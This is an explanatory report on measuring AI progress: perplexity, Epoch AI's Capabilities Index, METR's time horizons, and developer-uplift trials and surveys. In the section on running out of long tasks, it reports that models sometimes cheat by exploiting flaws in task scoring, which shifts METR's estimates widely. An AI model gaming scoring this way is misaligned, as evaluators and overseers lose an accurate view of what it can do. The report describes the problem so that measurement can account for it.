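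Perplexity missed much of the progress made in those flat years. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models gained about 28 points on the ECI. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers, and from letting models reason at length before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity also leaves out the tools a model can use, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. In 2025, perplexity alone would have suggested that progress had almost stopped.

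Part of the pattern could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 200 tokens instead of 250, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. The log-perplexity of a model that predicted the code as a whole equally well would rise from, say, 1.0 to 1.25. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the new tokenizer could have hidden some real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data.

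Even accurate scores would be hard to read as a rate of progress, because nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so the minimum is above zero. If it is 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes about half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of what remains. If the minimum is 0.30, the first step removes 25% of the avoidable error and the second only 17% of the remainder.

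Pachocki expects that AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. He concedes that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, so a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress even if good ideas were plentiful. He wants developers to share their perplexity scores and agree on limits based partly on them, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he proposed no first limit or date.

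Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test set. To make such comparisons, other companies would need a common test set and a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested bits per byte, which divides the prediction error by the length of the original text instead of the number of tokens.

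## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the change of pace in 2024

To measure pace over several years, researchers need old and new models on the same scale. A benchmark can compare models released close together, but a test that suits a model from 2022 is far too easy for one from 2026. Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 to address this problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind.

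### Why one benchmark can't show a long trend

A benchmark can distinguish between models only when their scores are well above zero and well below the maximum, and frontier models pass through that range quickly. Two models that can't answer any of the questions both score zero, even if one is far worse than the other. Once the best models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and a good model and a much better one get almost the same score.

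Steady progress looks uneven on a single test even before the test saturates, because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. In this invented example, the best model improves by exactly one unit of capability every year.

| Year | Capability minus the test's difficulty | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | – |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
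| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

Anyone who followed only this test would report an acceleration in the first three years and a slowdown in the last two.

### Joining tests that different models took

Ho and colleagues assume that a single number can describe each model's capability, much as a rating describes a chess player's strength. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale and a slope, which controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty:

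score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores σ(0), or 50%. The table above uses a slope of 1.

The index can compare two models that took different tests if other models connect those tests. For example, an older model that took only test X can be compared with a newer one that took only test Y if a third model took both.

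| Model | Score on test X | Score on test Y | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 27% | – | −1 |
| Linking | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Newer | – | 73% | 4 |

If we set the difficulty of test X to 0 and both slopes to 1, the older model's 27% on test X is σ(−1), so its capability is −1. The linking model's 88% on test X is σ(2), so its capability is 2. The linking model scored 27% on test Y, so test Y's difficulty is one unit above that model's capability, at 3. The newer model's 73% on test Y is σ(1), so its capability is 4, five units above the older model's. Neither test could have measured that gap well alone, because the newer model would have scored about 98% on test X and the older one about 2% on test Y.

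The result depends on the slopes. If test Y has a slope of 2, the same scores put its difficulty at 2.5 and the newer model at 3, only four units above the older one. With a second linking model, the two linking models' scores on test X would give the distance between them, and their scores on test Y would then give that test's slope.

Ho and colleagues took benchmark scores from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. The size of a unit on the index is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two. Globaia, a website that charts the index, notes that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI refits the index with new data. Refitting all the models together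 keeps their scores comparable over time. Globaia used a different index until November 2026 but dropped it because a new version had re-scored only the newest models, which made comparisons back to 2023 impossible.

### The break in April 2024

To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and calculated scores for 149 models released up to December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record when they came out and fitted a line that could bend once. Chen and colleagues had fitted a similar line to paper counts, but they chose the date of the bend in advance, while Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates and chose the one that left the smallest squared errors. Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data.

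| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 8, 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration, although the unrounded slopes give 85%. That difference matters less than the uncertainty in the ratio of the slopes, whose interval runs from a modest speed-up to a tripling.

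A line that can bend always fits at least as well as one that can't, so Epoch AI compared the two with criteria that penalize extra parameters. One of these, the Akaike information criterion, favored the bent line by a ratio of 13.5 to 1. With only 17 data points, the usual small-sample correction would reduce that to about 4 to 1. The bent line also scored better on this criterion in 90% of 2,000 resamples of the record-setting models, and on a stricter criterion in about 80%. This is good but not overwhelming evidence of an acceleration.

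The early data are the weakest part of the evidence. By the published scores, only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those six date from the 14 weeks between December 2021 and March 2022. Few benchmarks cover models that old. The 90% interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, a record-holder from January 2022, runs from 94 to 127, so the data don't rule out that it was as good as GPT-4. Epoch AI warns against relying on individual scores from before 2023 but reports that leaving those models out doesn't substantially change its conclusions. Leaving them out could make the earlier period look slower, since the record rose by less than one point in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The lack of early data therefore casts more doubt on the size of the acceleration than on whether there was one.

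Epoch AI also required the two parts of the line to meet. If a new technique had raised models' scores by several points at once and progress had then continued at its old rate, the fitted line would have shown some of that jump as a steeper slope.

### Competing curves and four measures

Epoch AI's later study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, allowed for such a jump and used a harder test, checking how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted all eight of its curves to scores up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of the following six months. It then added the next AI model's score to the data and repeated the process. A complicated curve can follow old scores closely and still predict new ones badly, so this test doesn't automatically favor curves that bend.

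Epoch AI applied the test to four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write working code under tight limits. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration.

Across those three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The lines didn't have to meet, so they could show a jump as well as a change in slope. The data showed both, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. This approach benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models before the first ones appeared in September 2024. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well.

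WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's rules may be the reason. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under those conditions. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

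The agreement among the other three measures is weaker evidence of a general speedup than it looks, because they cover many of the same models and mostly test programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. A safety team that relies on a model's judgment can't assume from these results that judgment has improved as quickly.

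### The pace through 2026

The faster pace has continued but has not increased much further. In its updated series, which covers models released up to August 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The best models without reasoning improved by six points a year.

The record rose at nearly the same rate in both parts of the period. From OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, it rose from 136.6 to 150.0, or 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose to 162.5, or 14.9 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came close to that score in July but did not beat it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 167 in September, according to Epoch AI, which raises the rate since GPT-5 to about 16 points a year. A difference of one or two points a year is too small to count as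 a new acceleration, because the 90% interval around Fable 5's score is more than six points wide.

If the pace of progress among released models had doubled again in early 2026, the index would probably have shown it by September. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling within two to three months. But the simulated change was sudden, and a gradual one would take longer to detect. In the real data, the interval for the date of the 2024 break is 17 months wide, even with 20 months of scores after it.

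Models with restricted access are harder to place on the index. Todd reported in spring 2026 that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview roughly on the post-2024 trend, though it was ahead of trend on Anthropic's own version of the index.

A model's score on one benchmark isn't enough to extend the ECI series. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1. In the ECI's formula, that gain corresponds to a capability increase of about 0.59 divided by the benchmark's slope, so the model improved by 0.59 units if the slope is 1, but by half as much if it is 2. Estimating the slope requires fitting the formula to results from many other models and tests.

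### Whether every point is the same size

A claim about acceleration assumes that a one-point gain near 120 on the ECI represents as much progress as a one-point gain near 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nothing justifies this assumption. Each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of heating, but the size of each step in the ECI comes from the logistic curve. Under that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a test counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two, but other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores equally well.

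The objection matters for the 2024 finding because the speedup depends on how the scale is spaced. If we stretch every distance below about 127, the best score at the break, by a factor of 1.85 and leave the rest of the scale alone, every model keeps its rank, but the best score rises at the same rate before and after April 2024. To reject the stretched scale, one has to assume that scores on all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape, and according to the essay, real benchmarks fit that shape to varying degrees. The estimate that a year's progress now takes 6.4 months depends on the same assumption.

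The essay accepts that replacing the logistic curve with another common one would change small details more than the overall picture. The stretched scale is also an odd choice, because it changes at exactly the score the frontier had reached in April 2024. Steady units are the simpler reading unless there is an independent reason for a change at that point, but simplicity is the only argument for them.

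Comparing how long two groups of models took to cross the same stretch of the scale avoids this problem, because the size of the units doesn't matter. In Epoch AI's series, the record was 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6 twelve weeks later. Models without reasoning took about eight months to get from 130.0 to above 136.6, with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models therefore covered that distance faster on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. This confirms the early jump but not the steeper slope that followed, because models without reasoning never covered the higher part of the scale.

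### New tests for new models

Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models they expect to see next. As reasoning models arrived in 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, the tasks reasoning models do best. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the same improvement in a model raises its score more.

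The ECI's formula includes slopes to correct for this, but the correction may be incomplete. Epoch AI's fit includes a penalty that pulls the slopes toward one another, which keeps sparse data from producing extreme values. Without that penalty, the newer benchmarks' slopes are about twice as steep as the older ones'. In the example with tests X and Y, treating a slope of 2 as 1 made the newer model look five units better than the older one instead of four. A similar error across the newer benchmarks would make progress after 2024 look faster than it was.

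The other measures don't settle the matter. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, so this explanation also predicts its straight line. METR's time horizon bends upward at about the point where models move from a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, which may have steeper slopes. The two bends may therefore come from the same measurement flaw, in which case they don't confirm each other. The essay presents its case as far from conclusive, and newer tests would also have steeper slopes if researchers had become better at designing them.

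Using the same benchmarks throughout would answer the objection, but few are both easy enough for 2023 models and hard enough for 2026 models. Epoch AI calls this shortage the main limitation of its study and wants to add benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

### Why progress sped up

If the acceleration is real, reasoning models explain much of it, and later scores suggest it was more than a single boost. Counting from o1 in December 2024, which leaves out the largest jump, the best score still rose by about 13.4 points a year through June 2026. If progress had returned to eight points a year after o1, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 154 instead of 162.5.

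Models without reasoning also had an unusually slow year before the break. In Epoch AI's series, the best score among these models rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year. Some of the contrast between the two periods may therefore be due to the time other developers took to catch up with GPT-4. Some of the later speed-up also occurred in models without reasoning.

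AI tools are an unlikely cause, because the acceleration came too early. OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo one day after Epoch AI's estimated date for the change. In METR's tests, that model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about seven minutes. A model this limited can't have nearly doubled the pace of research across the industry. The 2024 acceleration is therefore not evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and it shows that the pace can change a great deal for other reasons.

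The faster pace could also be temporary. Before reasoning models, developers used so little compute for post-training that they could increase it many times over at little cost. Once post-training takes up a large share of total compute, it can grow only as fast as the total does. Progress would then slow unless total compute grew faster or researchers found better methods. The index showed no such slowdown through September 2026.

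## The length of tasks that models can complete

The size of a point on the ECI depends on the index's formula. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in minutes and hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. By METR's figures, time horizons have also grown faster than any other public measure, at about 17-fold a year since 2024, though that rate depends heavily on the starting date.

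### From human hours to a model's score

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

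METR then gives the model tools, runs it six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is 50%. The table shows the curve for an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6.

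| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes a human strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. Models often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore don't count as a thousand-hour task, because each can be solved separately.

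A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knows the code would often need less.

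The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Because σ(x) reaches 80% at x = ln 4, or about 1.39, the 80% point lies 1.39/β doublings below the 50% point. With a β of 0.6 that is 2.3 doublings, so the invented model's 80% horizon is one-fifth of two hours, or 24 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about four hours for the same model.

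In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is too low a bar to show whether anyone can rely on a model. This is a good reason not to treat a model's horizon as the length of task one can hand over to it. The objection matters less for measuring pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate if β stays the same from one model to the next. METR finds that the two trends are very similar.

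### How the starting date changes the trend

In METR's original data, published in March 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated the doubling time from three starting dates. The yearly growth factors below are 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

| Trend since | Original tasks: doubling time in days | Growth per year | Enlarged set: doubling time in days | Growth per year |
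|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 3.6x | 196 | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 4.6x | 131 (107–161) | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 | 10x | 89 | 17x |

The brackets show METR's confidence intervals, where it published them. METR did not retest the oldest models on the enlarged set, so the 196-day figure in the fourth column relies on the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

A later starting date can reveal a real acceleration. If growth sped up in 2024, a trend that begins in 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones and hides some of the change. But a short period magnifies measurement errors. Suppose horizons double every 200 days, but METR measures the first model's horizon at half its true value. Over 1,600 days, the data would show nine doublings instead of eight, for a doubling time of 178 days. Over 400 days, they would show three instead of two, or one every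 133 days. Fitting a line through many models reduces the effect of such an error, but METR's enlarged set covers only 11 record-setting models, and even fewer remain when the trend starts in 2024. Anyone who picks a starting date after seeing the chart is also likely to pick a low point.

The choice of tasks can also change the measured rate. METR put an early version of GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original tasks, and at 3.5 and 320 minutes on the enlarged set. Over the 32 months between the two models, the implied doubling time falls from 5.6 months to 4.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

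METR's intervals are consistent with steady growth on the original tasks, where any doubling time between 162 and 211 days fits both the trend since 2019 and the trend since 2023. On the enlarged set, the interval since 2023 ends at 161 days, just below the range for the whole period, so the results narrowly favor an acceleration. METR published no interval for the trends since 2024, which show the fastest growth. The published intervals come from resampling tasks and runs, so they don't account for how the slope might change with a different handful of models.

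Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another reason to distrust the steepest figures. He reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was at the bottom of the two-to-30-minute range in 2023, and by December 2024 OpenAI's o1 had passed the top of it, with a horizon of about 40 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in that period is probably due to how little the tasks in this range differ in difficulty.

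In January 2026, one of the measure's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, doubling every three and a half months. The easy stretch can't explain this growth, because the best models started that period at about an hour, well past it. But the evidence for this growth is thin, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* drew on few tasks of the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 between one and four hours, the range the best models crossed in 2025.

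### Errors in the human times

If METR's human times are all wrong by the same factor, the horizons are wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time is unaffected. Multiplying every length by *k* adds log₂ *k* to every point on the logarithmic chart, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in those times matter. METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

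ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the chart would understate both recent models' horizons and how fast horizons are growing.

### The March correction and later readings

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. METR (2026) reported that the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. This kind of error affects the newest models most because they pass most of the tasks, which puts their 50% point near the longest ones. There, a curve that is slightly too flat overestimates the horizon by a lot.

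The correction hardly affects the trend. A doubling time of 89 days implies about eight doublings in two years. A 20% cut at the end of that period would remove about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 92 days.

Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months than to three. Poleg charts METR's results file, with 26 models up to April 2026, and gives METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for all years and 129 days (4.2 months) since 2023. The 129-day figure means sevenfold growth a year and is almost the same as the 131 days METR found in January. The newer models support the faster pace since 2023 but don't show that it has kept rising. The 89-day figure remains the least certain of the three.

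The ECI suggests a similar change. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, Epoch AI's estimate of 8.3 points a year before the break in 2024 would mean a doubling every 7.2 months, and 14 points a year would mean one every 4.3 months. The close match adds little independent support, since the rule comes from models that appear in both series. Epoch AI also compared four measures and found that three had accelerated, including the time horizon.

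### Running out of long tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if its tasks include plenty that the model fails. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. Timing one 16-hour task with three people takes at least 48 hours of expert work, and some of those people may fail the task.

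In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks she considered that prediction much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours in the January table, so the interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with anything from no growth to more than three and a half doublings.

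In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artifact. Older comparisons are noisy too. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though the two models came out 15 months apart and the newer one was obviously better. Models that took the same tasks can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap, but the overlap makes it hard to date a change in pace to within a few months.

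When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 16-hour model is followed by a 32-hour model after four months and a 64-hour model after eight. METR could not distinguish the last two with these tasks, so it could not measure progress during the period when AI tools might have begun to speed up research. The 80% horizon is further from the limit, since Mythos Preview's was only about four hours. But it depends more on the slope of the curve, and an error in β changes it even when the 50% horizon stays the same.

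Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Models sometimes get a task marked as solved by exploiting a flaw in its scoring, and METR must decide how to count those runs. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in two of six runs, cheats in three and fails in one. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR drops those runs, and 83% if cheating counts as success. With so few long tasks, differences like these can move the whole curve. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, which equals a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

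The series also has gaps because METR doesn't test every model. After its update of May 8, 2026, its list still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. If METR skips a record-setting model, the chart shows the advance only when a later model matches it, so progress looks slower at first and then more sudden.

### Longer tasks and messier ones

In METR's update of November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but that alone isn't evidence of further acceleration. The lengths of the new tasks are also estimates,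 so adding longer tasks doesn't remove the doubt about how long tasks take people.

The models did much worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time calculated from tasks that software can check may therefore be a poor measure of how fast models are improving at choosing what to research.

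Data from inside AI companies raise a similar doubt about ordinary research work. Naam finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that use the ECI to extend METR's chart are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, but even a tenfold difference would leave the estimates three or four times as long as Naam's figures.

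A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task in March and October, which is enough to draw a rough version of METR's curve for each month. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

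| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely moves because the curve became flatter (β fell from 0.69 to 0.46), meaning that success on long tasks rose faster than reliability on short ones. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. But the calculation agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's chart predict. The slower growth of the 80% horizon may be more relevant to a researcher who has to check every result that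 might be wrong.

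## How much AI tools speed up researchers

A model can complete long tasks in a test and still save a researcher little time, because someone has to explain the work to it and check the result. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the gain that people get from AI. Some studies measure uplift as speed on a single task and others as the value of a month's work, and the results can differ widely.

### The 2025 trial

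*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial published by METR in July 2025, remains one of the cleanest measurements of how AI tools affect programmers' speed, although the tools it tested are long out of date. The trial recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. Because they defined the tasks before the flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into several or by writing longer code.

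The trial compared average completion times:

change in time = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so they worked at about 84% of their normal speed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

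The conditions favored the developers over the AI tools, because the developers knew the projects well and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, with strict quality standards. Only 44% of the developers had previously used the code editor Cursor, the study's main AI tool. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

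Other programmers gained from even simpler tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined experiments at three companies with 4,867 developers, a random subset of whom got an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and less experienced developers gained the most. This is consistent with METR's result, since METR studied experts working on code they knew well. However, task counts can rise simply because people divide their work into smaller pieces.

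### The tasks missing from the follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools. It included ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. The last column of the table converts the change in time into a speed.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
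| Follow-up: returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Follow-up: new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR believes the true gain was larger than measured. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

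Suppose a developer has work that would take 100 hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on half of it and 60% on the other half, so the work takes 45 + 20 = 65 hours with AI, a saving of 35%. If the developer submits only the first half, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Assigning tasks by coin flip makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks but can't correct for the tasks left out.

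*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. This fits METR's explanation, because the tasks that looked best suited to AI did benefit more. But 12% is modest, so the missing tasks would need much larger gains than the submitted ones for the true average to be high.

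The recorded times had problems too. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so it was hard to tell how long the first task took. Some never finished the tasks they had to do without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a material speedup from recent models, but METR's fuller account calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that speedup.

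### Speed and value in surveys

Because the trial method was failing, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording.

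Speed can exceed value because cheap tasks attract time. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up a tenth of the working week and AI speeds up nothing else, the average speedup over the week is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x

The academic did in one week what used to take 3.9 weeks. But without AI, the website would probably not exist, and the research is no further along than if the academic had spent that week on something else of similar value.

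The respondents put their value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x a year later. Becker and colleagues' trial is a reason to discount such answers, since its participants overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could view the published work of two and was confident that both had exaggerated.

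The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer a long survey about AI. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers how valuable their staff's work is, rather than ask individuals how fast they are. In a separate review, METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report offered little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

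### From more code to more software

Company records don't depend on workers' memories or flattering views of themselves, but they measure output rather than value. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and found that monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

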